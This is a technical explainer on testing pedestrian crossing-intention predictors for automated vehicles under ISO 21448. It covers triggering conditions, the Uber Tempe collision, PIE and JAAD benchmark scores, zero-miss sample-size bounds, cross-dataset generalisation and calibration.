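| | Miss rate by day | Miss rate at night | Share seen at night | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 1% | 6% | 60% | 4.0% |
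| No umbrella | 0.5% | 5% | 15% | 1.2% |

Umbrellas seem to more than triple the miss rate, but much of the difference arises because people in this example carry them mostly at night. To remove the effect of darkness, the analyst gives both groups the same mix of day and night:

P(miss | do(umbrella)) = Σ P(miss | umbrella, light) × P(light).

The sum runs over day and night, and "do" means that the analyst asks what would happen if people carried umbrellas regardless of the light. If 20% of all crossings happen at night, the rates become 2.0% with an umbrella and 1.4% without. The company would gain more from improving the predictor's performance at night than from collecting pictures of umbrellas. But the calculation depends on a correct diagram. If umbrella carriers also walk faster and the diagram omits speed, the calculation still attributes the effect of speed to the umbrella.

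Adee's data-mining method is meant to find such omissions. In his case study of a LiDAR system that detects vehicles, experts first drew a network of the conditions they thought would cause missed detections, including occlusion, reflections and weather. An algorithm then picked out the test scenes whose misses were improbable according to that network. The experts looked through these scenes and proposed new causes, most often traffic density and vehicle dimensions.

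Adding traffic density to the network reduced the number of improbable scenes by about a quarter, so the experts accepted it as a triggering condition. Adding what the vehicles were doing increased the number by 29%, and the experts rejected it. In 29 scenes, nearly half of those flagged for missed detections, the experts could not suggest a new cause.

The method can find a condition only if the data contain examples of it. Adee's recordings contained 199,645 data points from highways and only 863 from urban roads, so he could not determine whether road type mattered. Similarly, the company would not be able to discover from Toronto video what goes wrong on a wet European street.

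### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with street lighting, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the automated driving system had classified her and where it had expected her to go.

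| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
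| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified the woman walking across the road as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its typical goal and its earlier positions. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally had the goal of following that lane, and objects classified as "other" had no goal. The system discarded the earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily. By the time it predicted that she would be in the car's way, it was too late to steer around her, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

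The system also assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This gap alone might not have been fatal, because the system could still predict a crossing from the measured velocity of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. The unstable classification was a performance limitation, while the missing goal and the discarded positions were specification gaps. An FMEA that assessed these weaknesses separately might have accepted each of them.

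The company knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operators reported meeting such pedestrians occasionally and had been trained for it. Accident statistics would not have revealed the hazard, since ten years of crash records for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. A company working through Clause 7 should therefore question its test drivers as well as its engineers.

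Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for crossings away from crosswalks. It then ran the crash's sensor data through a newer version. According to Uber, the new version would have classified the woman correctly from about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The rerun is evidence that the revised software handles this collision, which its developers already knew about.

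The same kind of failure could affect both Uber's system, which predicted paths from assigned goals, and the Toronto predictor, which learns from video. If the detector labels a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, the predictor may never produce a crossing probability for her.

### A list for the Toronto predictor

The company's first list might look like this.

| Potential triggering condition | Potential insufficiency | Kind | Expected error | Test |
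|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, distant figure | Too few pixels to show how the person moves | Performance | Missed crossing, which later predictions may correct | Stage the same crossing at several distances |
| Person half hidden by a parked van | The model receives only part of the body | Performance; also specification if the requirements ignore hidden areas | Late or missed crossing | Cover more and more of the figure in recorded video; use a dummy on a track |
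| Rain at night | Glare and drops blur the image | Performance | Either error | Repeat staged crossings wet and dry, by day and at night |
| Running child | The model has learned from walking adults | Performance; also specification if the requirements assume walking pace | Missed crossing | Vary body size and speed separately in simulation |
| Group that splits up at the kerb | The tracker merges people or swaps their identities | Performance | Missed crossing for one person, false alarm for another | Stage groups and score each person separately |
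| Person pushing a bicycle away from a crosswalk | The detector's label changes; the requirements leave out such crossings | Both | Missed crossing | Stage it with and without the bicycle, at a crosswalk and away from one |
| Skateboarder | The person moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data | Performance; also specification if "pedestrian" means someone on foot | Missed crossing | Film the same person walking and riding |
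| Local crossing customs | The same cues precede different behaviour | Specification | Either error | Count how often each cue precedes a crossing in the new city |

*PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 21448 uses the skateboarder to illustrate an unknown hazardous scenario. In this scenario, which readers of the example can no longer treat as unknown, the detection algorithm ignores the skateboarder, who is moving faster than the pedestrians it was trained on.

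Speed also causes trouble for a crossing predictor because faster pedestrians are farther from the road when it must predict whether they will cross, one to two seconds before they step out. At that point, an adult walking at 1.4 metres per second is about 1.4 to 2.8 metres from the road, while a child running at 4 metres per second is 4 to 8 metres away. A model trained mostly on adults may have learned that people that far away stay off the road.

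To separate the two kinds of insufficiency, the company can ask whether a component that met every written requirement would still go wrong. If so, the specification has a gap, and somebody has to write the missing requirement before anyone can test against it. If not, the requirements are sound, and the company needs a better sensor, more training data or a narrower operational design domain. Sometimes better performance cannot help because, for example, no camera can show a child completely hidden by a van. The specification then has to require the car to slow down where a child could be hidden.

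The distinction is less clear for a learned model because its training data partly serve as its specification. Nobody at the company wrote down how people in Toronto behave at the kerb, but the model learned it from examples. It can reproduce those examples perfectly and still be wrong in a city with other customs, which is why the table lists customs as a gap in the specification.

The entries also differ in how much evidence supports them. The Tempe collision supports the bicycle entry. Gu and colleagues had trouble detecting and tracking distant people and groups, but that is a different task from predicting whether someone will cross. The entries on the running child and local customs are plausible guesses until the company tests them.

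### Conditions without a name

Engineers can list "rain" as a condition, but a learned model's errors depend on patterns in its input that people may have no word for. The 29 scenes that Adee's experts could not explain may include such patterns, or they may be due to chance.

One way to look for these patterns is to measure which inputs the model relies on. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) did this for five crossing predictors on the PIE dataset. The researchers shuffled the values of one input at a time, such as the car's speed, among the recorded cases and left the other inputs unchanged. If accuracy falls, the model was using that input. They shuffled values only among cases in a similar context, such as pedestrians at four-way intersections, because mixing very different situations can distort the result.

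Shuffling the pedestrian's bounding box lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. Shuffling the car's speed or the image around the pedestrian lowered it by about 5 points, and shuffling body pose lowered it by just over 1. So if umbrellas cause misses in models like these, lost pose information is unlikely to be the main reason.

Azarmi and colleagues note that the bounding box stays reliable in PIE even when something hides part of the pedestrian, because the dataset supplies it. On the road, a detector has to draw the box, and a parked van that partly hides the pedestrian can degrade the input that matters most. Tests that use the dataset's own boxes will miss this triggering condition.

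The result for speed is more worrying. A model given only the car's speed reached an F1 score of 0.74. F1 combines the share of crossers the model identifies with the share of its crossing predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Three of the five full models have published scores between 0.64 and 0.71, although the test conditions may not be identical. The cars in the recordings had human drivers, who often slowed down for people about to cross. Azarmi and colleagues suggest that a model given speed learns to predict the driver's behaviour instead of the pedestrian's.

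If the predictor in an automated car misses a pedestrian who is about to cross, there is no human driver to slow down. The planner holds the car's speed, and the predictor then treats the steady speed as further evidence that nobody will cross. An STPA diagram would show this loop. Azarmi and colleagues tested part of it by taking crossing cases where the car was slowing down and swapping in speeds from cases where it was not. The F1 score fell by 9.7%. When they replaced speed with the rate at which the distance to the pedestrian changed, the corresponding fall was 6.1%, but the models did not become more accurate overall.

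The models also did badly when the car's motion was misleading. In 17 cases a pedestrian crossed while the car was accelerating, and the five models each predicted between 2 and 7 of these crossings. With so few cases, even the best result is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 67%. In another 28 cases the car was turning at a green light and the pedestrian was crossing the road it was turning into. The models each predicted between 6 and 13 of these.

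The company should therefore add two conditions to its list:

- **The car is not slowing down.** The insufficiency is a reliance on the driver's reaction, and the expected error is a missed crossing. The company can test for it by replaying recorded crossings with altered speeds.
- **The car is turning at a green light.** The models may lack information about where the car is heading, so the expected error is again a missed crossing. Azarmi and colleagues suggest adding the car's heading as an input, which the company can test on staged turns.

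An engineer thinking about streets and pedestrians would probably not have listed the first condition, since it describes the car. Both are limits of performance. The study could find them because PIE records speed and traffic lights, but PIE contains only footage from clear daylight, so the same analysis cannot test the predictor in rain or darkness.

Automatic scenario classification sorts recordings by what the pedestrians do. Gu and colleagues' PCICF software detects and tracks the people in a video and records when they pass through each of six zones in front of the car. It turns this sequence into a barcode-like pattern and compares it with a dictionary of 104 simulated crossings, which differ in the number of people, their spacing, direction and timing.

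Gu and colleagues tested PCICF on 158 crossing sequences from PIE. It matched 85% of single pedestrians walking from left to right to the correct pattern, and 80% of those walking from right to left. In one failure, it counted a person printed on a tram's billboard as a second pedestrian. It did worse on irregular groups and on people crossing in both directions, where the best match in the dictionary was often only about 30% similar to the recording.

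The company could use PCICF, which does not itself test predictors, to sort unlabelled video from the new city by crossing pattern, and then calculate the predictor's miss rate for each pattern. It could collect more examples of patterns that are common in the new city but rare in the Toronto data. Gu and colleagues also suggest using the software to flag crossings that match nothing in the dictionary, which someone could then inspect.

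The software keeps only people who cross from one side of the road to the other and discards anyone who waits at the kerb or turns back, so it cannot help with false alarms. It also describes crossings by position and timing alone. If the predictor fails on a certain reflection from wet tarmac, the misses will be spread over many of the 104 patterns and may not stand out in any of them.

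## Testing known scenarios on data from the same source

Clause 10 of ISO 21448 covers the evaluation of known scenarios. The company tests whether the car and its elements respond well enough to the situations it has identified, including the conditions on its Clause 7 list. The easiest way to test the predictor alone is to run it on recorded street scenes kept out of the training data and count the errors.

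Researchers test crossing predictors by splitting one collection of video into training and test sets. The two sets show different pedestrians but share the same cameras and places, so this is a same-source test. A benchmark score covers only part of what Clause 10 requires, because the collection is a general sample of street scenes, not a list of hazardous conditions.

### The benchmark and its datasets

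Early results were hard to compare. In *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (2021), Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos reviewed 14 models and found that the input ranged from a single frame to ten seconds of video. Many models predicted only the very next frame. Some researchers also scored predictions made after the pedestrian had stepped into the road, when the crossing was already visible, which raised their average scores.

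The benchmark sets the usual 16 frames of input and the usual gap of one to two seconds. It also gives every model the same split into training data, validation data (which developers use to choose settings) and test data. Most later papers follow this protocol on two datasets: JAAD, introduced in *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017), and the larger PIE, introduced in *PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019).

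| | PIE | JAAD, behavioural subset | JAAD, all pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Six hours from Toronto in clear weather | 346 short clips from several countries in varied weather | The same clips |
| Pedestrians who cross | 512 | 495 | 495 |
| Others | 1,322 | 191, described as about to cross | The same 191 and 2,100 more, far from the road |
| Pedestrian tracks in the test set | 719 | 276 | 1,023 |

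The PIE counts in the table add up to 1,834 pedestrians, whereas *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (Yao, Atkins and colleagues, 2021) reports 1,842. The difference is too small to matter here.

The weather matters more, because a company relying on this protocol could not test the "rain at night" entry on its list. PIE has no rain, and the benchmark drops 23 JAAD clips because of low resolution, bad weather or darkness.

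### Which score shows missed crossings

Papers usually report five scores. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pedestrians cross, and a model correctly predicts 100 of these crossings, misses the other 100 and raises 20 false alarms.

| Score | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct predictions ÷ all predictions | 0.88 |
| Precision | Crossers caught ÷ everyone labelled a crosser | 0.83 |
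| Recall | Crossers caught ÷ all crossers | 0.50 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.63 |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | Chance that a random crosser gets a higher probability than a random non-crosser | Needs the probabilities themselves |

Only recall directly measures missed crossings, because the miss rate is 1 − recall. The model in the example misses half of the crossers and is still 88% accurate. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It is useful for comparing models, but a car's predictor runs at one threshold, and a model with a high AUC can still miss many crossers at that threshold.

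In the comparison table that Landry and Akhloufi published with TrajFusionNet+, PedFormer has the highest accuracy of the 16 models on the full JAAD data, 0.93. It also has the lowest recall, 0.46, which means it misses more than half of the crossing cases.

Recall alone is no better as a target. Landry and Akhloufi also retrained several models on PIE and JAAD together, without the car's speed as an input. The model from *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intention with Feature Fusion and Spatio-Temporal Attention* then had perfect recall on JAAD, but its precision and accuracy were both 0.20, the same scores a model would get by labelling everyone a crosser.

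A reader can also use the scores to work out what share of the test cases were crossers:

share of crossers = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision).

In the example, this gives 0.12 ÷ 0.6, or 20%. It gives about 18% for TrajFusionNet+ on JAAD, but only about 9% for PedFormer. The two models were apparently tested on different mixes of people, and high accuracy is easier to reach when fewer of those people cross.

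The mix also affects what a model learns. Kotseruba and colleagues compared three models on JAAD with and without the 2,100 pedestrians who are far from the road. Including them raised the models' overall scores by 10 to 20%, but it also made missed crossings, the more dangerous kind of error, more common. The share of crossing cases that all three models missed rose from 3% to 10%, and the share that all three caught fell from 69% to 40%.

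### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

TrajFusionNet+, ADAPT and MTF-Net, three specialised models from 2026, have some of the highest published scores. Rahman, Zhou and colleagues describe ADAPT in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) and MTF-Net in *MTF-Net* (2026).

Other researchers have tried general-purpose vision-language models, which answer written questions about images or video. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) tests Gemini 2.5 Pro zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task, on short clips with the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) uses GPT-4V, also without retraining, but tunes the wording of the question on validation data.

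| Model | Test data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC | Looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajFusionNet+ | PIE | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1–2 s |
| | JAAD, all | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1–2 s |
| ADAPT | PIE | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1–2 s |
| | JAAD, all | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1–2 s |
| | JAAD, behavioural | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1–2 s |
| MTF-Net | PIE | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1–4 s |
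| | JAAD | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1–4 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | JAAD, behavioural | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1 s |
| GPT-4V | PIE | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | Next half-second |
| | JAAD | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 | Next half-second |

MTF-Net appears to be ahead, but its evaluation used a different data split and different observation lengths from the benchmark. Its scores imply that about a third of the test cases in each dataset were pedestrians who crossed, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in the rows above.

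Gemini's scores imply that about four in five of its test cases were crossers. Labelling everyone a crosser would have been about 80% accurate, compared with Gemini's 73%. Gemini's high precision is also easier to reach when so few people stay on the kerb. Its AUC does show some ability to tell crossers from non-crossers. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4V, so these results probably understate what the approach can do today.

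Small differences in the table mean little. *Bifold and Semantic Reasoning for Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2020) reports a standard deviation of 0.006 in F1 across 20 training runs of the same model from different random starting points. For PCPA, the model that Kotseruba and colleagues proposed with their benchmark, the standard deviation was 0.01. The difference in F1 between TrajFusionNet+ and its predecessor on PIE is also 0.01.

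Published figures for a single model vary even more between papers. PCPA's recall on PIE is 0.89 in Landry and Akhloufi's table, 0.83 in the MTF-Net paper, 0.81 in the ADAPT paper and 0.79 in the GPT-4V study. In Landry and Akhloufi's table, accuracy on PIE rises from 0.82 for a 2020 model to 0.93 for TrajFusionNet+, but the highest recall is 0.90, from a 2022 model. Later models have improved on PIE mostly by raising fewer false alarms.

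Some of the remaining skill may come from the human driver. When Landry and Akhloufi removed the car's speed from TrajFusionNet+, its recall on PIE fell from 0.88 to 0.76, which doubled its miss rate. This fits the earlier finding that models use the driver's braking as a cue. An ordinary same-source test can't reveal this weakness, because people drove the cars in the recordings.

Clause 10 would be easier to satisfy if the errors clustered in conditions an engineer can name. Kotseruba and colleagues looked for such clusters by comparing the cases that all, some or none of their three models predicted correctly. Occlusion, the pedestrian's apparent size, distance from the kerb and whether the person was watching traffic were distributed similarly across the groups. People crossing away from intersections were somewhat harder to predict in JAAD, but traffic signals and zebra markings made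 no clear difference in PIE. The models are old and the conditions mild, so rain or darkness could still produce a clear pattern. But a company that tests only its named conditions will probably miss many of the errors its predictor makes in ordinary daylight.

### What a test without misses proves

A same-source test can support a statistical bound on the error rate if the company fixes the model before the test and the test pedestrians are independent draws from some population of encounters. The bound applies to further draws from the same population, so a test on clear-weather data from Toronto covers only further clear-weather encounters in Toronto.

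The simplest case is a test in which the predictor misses nobody. Suppose its true miss rate is *p*. It catches each crosser with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that it catches all of *n* independent crossers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company wants a predictor this bad to pass only rarely, with a probability of at most δ:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln δ. Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

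*n* ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln δ is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the company needs roughly 3/*p* crossers without a miss.

| Miss rate to rule out | Crossers needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 14,978 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 149,786 |

The third row shows the limit of 0.0002 from the running example. Testing against that limit requires about 15,000 crossers. PIE has 512 crossers in six hours of video, so at that rate the company would need about 175 hours of video reserved for testing.

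If a predictor correctly predicted all 512 crossers in PIE, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 0.6%, or 29 times the limit. Even that bound is too low, because the 512 include people in the training data. If the test set has the same share of crossers as the whole dataset, it contains about 200, and predicting all of them correctly would show only that the miss rate is below 1.5%.

A predictor must also be much better than the limit to be likely to pass. One with a true miss rate of exactly one crosser in 5,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 14,978 crossers without a miss. For a 90% chance of passing, its true miss rate would have to be about one in 142,000, which is 28 times better than the limit. The company can plan a test that allows one miss, but that test needs about 23,700 crossers for the same confidence.

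A developer can't simply retrain the model after every failed test and try again, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If 20 versions are all exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the developer reuses the same test data, it also learns which people the model missed and can fix those cases without improving the model elsewhere. Researchers have been choosing models by their results on the PIE and JAAD test sets for years, so their published scores have a similar weakness.

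The company can apply the same formula separately to each condition on the Clause 7 list. Suppose one crosser in 50 carries an umbrella, and the company allots a tenth of all permitted misses to umbrella carriers. The predictor may then miss at most one umbrella carrier in 1,000, and testing this takes about 3,000 of them. Waiting for that many to appear would mean recording 150,000 crossings. Staging the crossings with actors is much faster, but the bound then covers only the actors' behaviour, and the company has to argue that real pedestrians behave similarly.

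Current predictors miss too many crossings to need such large tests. TrajFusionNet+ misses 12% of the crossing cases in PIE, which is 600 times the limit, although the 12% is measured per video window and the limit is per pedestrian. If the same rate held per pedestrian, a few dozen crossers would be enough to reject the model.

### What counts as one trial

Rasouli and Kotseruba call a pedestrian's whole track an "instance" and each piece of it that a model receives a "sample". The benchmark cuts several overlapping samples from every track. In PIE, each 16-frame sample starts about six frames after the previous one, so neighbouring samples share about ten frames. The 880 pedestrians in the training set produce 4,770 samples, more than five per person. In JAAD, neighbouring samples share 13 of their 16 frames.

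All the windows for one person come from about a second and a half of video. If an umbrella hides a woman's head in the first window, it probably hides her head in the others too. If the model misses her in one window, it is much more likely to miss her in the others, so the windows aren't independent trials.

Treating them as independent makes a test look larger than it is. At five windows each, the 512 crossers in PIE would yield 2,560 windows, and a perfect score would seem to limit the miss rate to 0.12%. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

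effective number = number of windows ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *m* is the number of windows per person and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0.9, the 2,560 windows are worth about 557 independent trials, hardly more than the number of people.

Multiplying the error rates makes the mistake worse. Suppose the model misses 12% of windows, and the car reacts if any one of a person's five windows triggers a warning. If the errors were independent, the predictor would miss a person with probability 0.12⁵, or 0.000025, which is one-eighth of the limit. If the errors always occurred together, it would miss 12% of people, which is 600 times the limit. The same model and recordings could therefore pass or fail depending on how correlated the errors are, which the window scores don't measure.

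Pedestrians in a test set aren't always independent. Two friends who cross side by side behave alike, and a van can hide both of them. PIE's test data all come from one of its six recording sets, so a peculiarity of that set, such as the position of the sun, could affect the predictions for hundreds of pedestrians. For errors with a shared cause like this, the independent unit is the recording, so adding pedestrians from the same drive adds very little evidence.

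*Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intentions at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) shows how much the choice of score and unit of analysis can change a validation result. The study used drone recordings of intersections without traffic lights in Aachen, Germany, and converted them to what a car's sensors would have picked up. This produced 10,628 observations, taken a tenth of a second apart, from 687 encounters between a pedestrian and a car. A simple classifier predicted crossings from the car's speed, the time to collision and how directly the pedestrian was moving towards the car's path.

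The main test used whole recordings that were kept out of the training data. The study warns against the common practice of picking test observations at random, because a model can then be tested on frames almost identical to ones it trained on. Mean accuracy per observation was 91.8%, but when results were counted by whole encounter, the classifier caught only 17 of 45 crossings, a recall of 38%.

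The contrast between 91.8% and 38% has several causes:

- **The score changed.** Recall was already low per observation, at 47%, and accuracy per encounter was 82%.
- **The rule changed.** An encounter counted as a predicted crossing only after ten positive predictions in a row, a strict requirement meant to eliminate false alarms.
- **The test set changed.** The study drew the 152 test encounters from all three sites, instead of holding out whole recordings.

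The 91.8% figure itself is also doubtful, because the study's counts of right and wrong predictions for the run with the median accuracy give an accuracy of only 76%.

The result per encounter is still more useful for a safety argument, because a car has to deal with a pedestrian over a whole encounter rather than in separate tenth-of-a-second observations. Many of the failures involved pedestrians who stopped and waited at the kerb, sometimes for several seconds, whether or not they then crossed. A long wait adds many observations to the total but counts as one encounter.

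As intended, the strict rule raised no false alarms in 107 encounters where nobody crossed. But by the same zero-failure bound, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence, whereas the running example allows needless hard braking for only 0.015% of non-crossers.

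## Testing on data from other places and cameras

The predictor's result on its Toronto test set covers only encounters like those in its training data. A cross-dataset test comes closer to what the company wants to know because it runs the predictor on recordings from a dataset not used in training, usually made in another place with another camera.

### How to run the test

The obvious comparison is between the predictor's score in Toronto and its score in the new city, but a drop has two possible explanations. Suppose the Toronto model misses 12% of crossers at home and 30% in the new city. If a model trained on local video also misses 28% there, the new city is simply harder to predict. If the local model misses only 12%, the Toronto training data explain most of the loss. To tell these cases apart, the company has to keep the test set and swap the training set:

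1. **Fix the task.** Both collections need the same length of input, the same gap before the event and the same definition of a crossing.
2. **Fix the model.** The design, the inputs and the training routine stay the same, and both training sets should contain a similar number of pedestrians.
3. **Swap the training source.** The company trains one copy on Toronto video and another on local video, and tests both on the same local pedestrians.
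4. **Freeze the settings.** The Toronto copy keeps the threshold chosen in Toronto, because a car arriving in a new city would have that threshold too.
5. **Measure several things.** Recall and the false-alarm rate show the errors at that threshold. AUC shows whether the model still ranks crossers above non-crossers.

If recall falls but AUC holds, a new threshold may fix the problem. If AUC falls too, the model separates the two groups less well, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

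### Eleven models away from home

Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) ran the first systematic study of this kind in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*. They compared eleven models: two that look at a single frame, three general video models, and six designed for pedestrians that use body pose and position, most of which also use images. They trained each model separately on PIE, the behavioural subset of JAAD and the full JAAD data, and tested every version on all three test sets. They removed speed as an input because JAAD describes the car's speed only in words such as "moving slow".

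All eleven models performed worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse. Some did worse than random guessing that labels the right proportion of people as crossers. The precision, recall and F1 of such guessing all equal the share of crossers, about 28% in PIE.

The ranking of the models also changed between datasets. No model was clearly best in a statistical comparison across the training and test sets, and two general video models, C3D and I3D, did as well as models built for the task. When Gesnouin and colleagues averaged the predictions of the three versions of each model, VGG16, which uses a single frame, had the highest AUC of the eleven models on the full JAAD data (0.76) and the second lowest on PIE (0.52). TrouSPI-net, a specialised model, came last on the full JAAD data and fourth on PIE. A company that chose its predictor by comparing models on data from the same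 source as their training data could easily pick the wrong one for another city.

The study's design limits what these results prove. The full JAAD data contain the behavioural subset, so a model trained on the full data and tested on the subset is still being tested on data from the same source. This was the only direction in which performance held up. The training sets also differ in size. By the study's count, the behavioural subset has 648 pedestrians in total and PIE has 1,842, so a model trained on JAAD may do badly on PIE partly because it was trained on too few pedestrians.

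Removing speed also takes away the models' best clue to what the human driver was about to do, which makes the test a fairer measure of pedestrian prediction. But if the predictor in the car uses speed, it is a different model from the one tested. The company can avoid this problem by logging speed the same way in both cities.

### Whether the probabilities can still be trusted

A planner that brakes gently at a crossing probability of 0.3 and hard at 0.8 needs those numbers to mean something. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right, and the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). For each prediction, the model's confidence is the larger of its two probabilities, so a crossing probability of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence that the person will stay. The tester sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence and calculates

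ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ ÷ *n*) × |accuracy in bin *m* − mean confidence in bin *m*|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m* and *n* is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 600 predictions and right in 80% of them, and 60% confident in another 400 and right in 60%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

A model can have a low ECE and still miss many crossings. If 7% of pedestrians cross, a model that assigns everyone a probability of 0.07 has an ECE of zero but, with a threshold of 0.5, misses everyone who crosses.

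Gesnouin and colleagues tested calibration on one of the video models, I3D, with several methods meant to improve it. Temperature scaling is the simplest. It divides the model's raw score *z* by a constant *T* before turning it into a probability:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)).

A temperature *T* above 1 pulls every probability towards one half, which corrects an overconfident model. The developer chooses *T* on validation data from the training source. Dropout methods run the network several times, switching off random parts each time, and average the results. A Bayesian last layer replaces the network's fixed final weights with probability distributions and averages the predictions over draws from them.

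In the table, the first number in each cell is the ECE of a model trained on data from the same source as the test set. The second is the ECE of the averaged predictions of three models, one for each training set.

| Method | PIE | JAAD, behavioural | JAAD, all | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.205 → 0.065 | 0.184 → 0.131 | 0.111 → 0.091 | 0.166 → 0.096 |
| Pretrained, no correction | 0.026 → 0.053 | 0.143 → 0.080 | 0.054 → 0.097 | 0.074 → 0.077 |
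| Dropout | 0.064 → 0.053 | 0.063 → 0.053 | 0.040 → 0.129 | 0.056 → 0.078 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.020 → 0.058 | 0.070 → 0.054 | 0.037 → 0.142 | 0.042 → 0.085 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.020 → 0.052 | 0.155 → 0.081 | 0.061 → 0.098 | 0.079 → 0.077 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.021 → 0.045 | 0.162 → 0.036 | 0.026 → 0.046 | 0.070 → 0.042 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest mean error on same-source data, 0.042, but this doubled to 0.085 on data from other sources, the worst result among the pretrained models. This is plausible, since a constant fitted to one dataset may not suit another. The Bayesian last layer's mean error fell from 0.070 to 0.042, and Gesnouin and colleagues call the method very promising. However, the improvement came entirely from the behavioural subset of JAAD. On the other two test sets, its error roughly doubled but stayed below that of the other methods.

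The second numbers are also a poor guide to performance in a new city. One of the three averaged models was always trained on data from the test set's own source, and for the JAAD test sets, two of the three were trained on JAAD. Averaging can itself improve calibration, because it pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. If three models give probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.65. The first row of the table suggests this happened, because the model without pretraining became better calibrated on all three test sets, and a move to unfamiliar data is unlikely to explain that.

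The company needs the ECE of a single Toronto model on pedestrians from the new city, which the study's calibration tables don't include. The company can measure it with a few hundred labelled examples of local pedestrians who did and didn't cross. It can also refit *T* on the same examples, since fitting one constant takes far less data than fitting a whole model.

### Training on both sources

A manufacturer would probably put one model with fixed weights into all its cars. To imitate this, Landry and Akhloufi trained TrajFusionNet+ on PIE and the full JAAD data together and tested it on each. They had to leave out speed, so the right comparison is with the versions they trained on a single dataset without speed.

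| Test set | Training data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | PIE | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| PIE | PIE and JAAD | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| JAAD, all | JAAD | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| JAAD, all | PIE and JAAD | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Adding a second source of data made the model slightly worse on PIE. On JAAD, accuracy rose by one point, but the miss rate more than doubled, from 16% to 38%. Part of this increase reflects a trade of fewer false alarms for more misses, since precision improved. But AUC also fell, so lowering the threshold would not fully recover the lost performance.

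The other models that Landry and Akhloufi retrained did no better. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 on PIE and from 0.33 to 0.66 on JAAD. The original TrajFusionNet was the best of them on JAAD, where it matched its successor, but it scored well below its successor on PIE.

The experiment doesn't test the model on an unfamiliar place, because the model was trained on both sources. It shows that a model trained on both may perform worse on one of them than a model trained on that one alone. If the company adds European video to its Toronto data, it should report the miss rate for each city separately, because a combined score could hide a result like the one on JAAD.

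### Place, camera, labels and people

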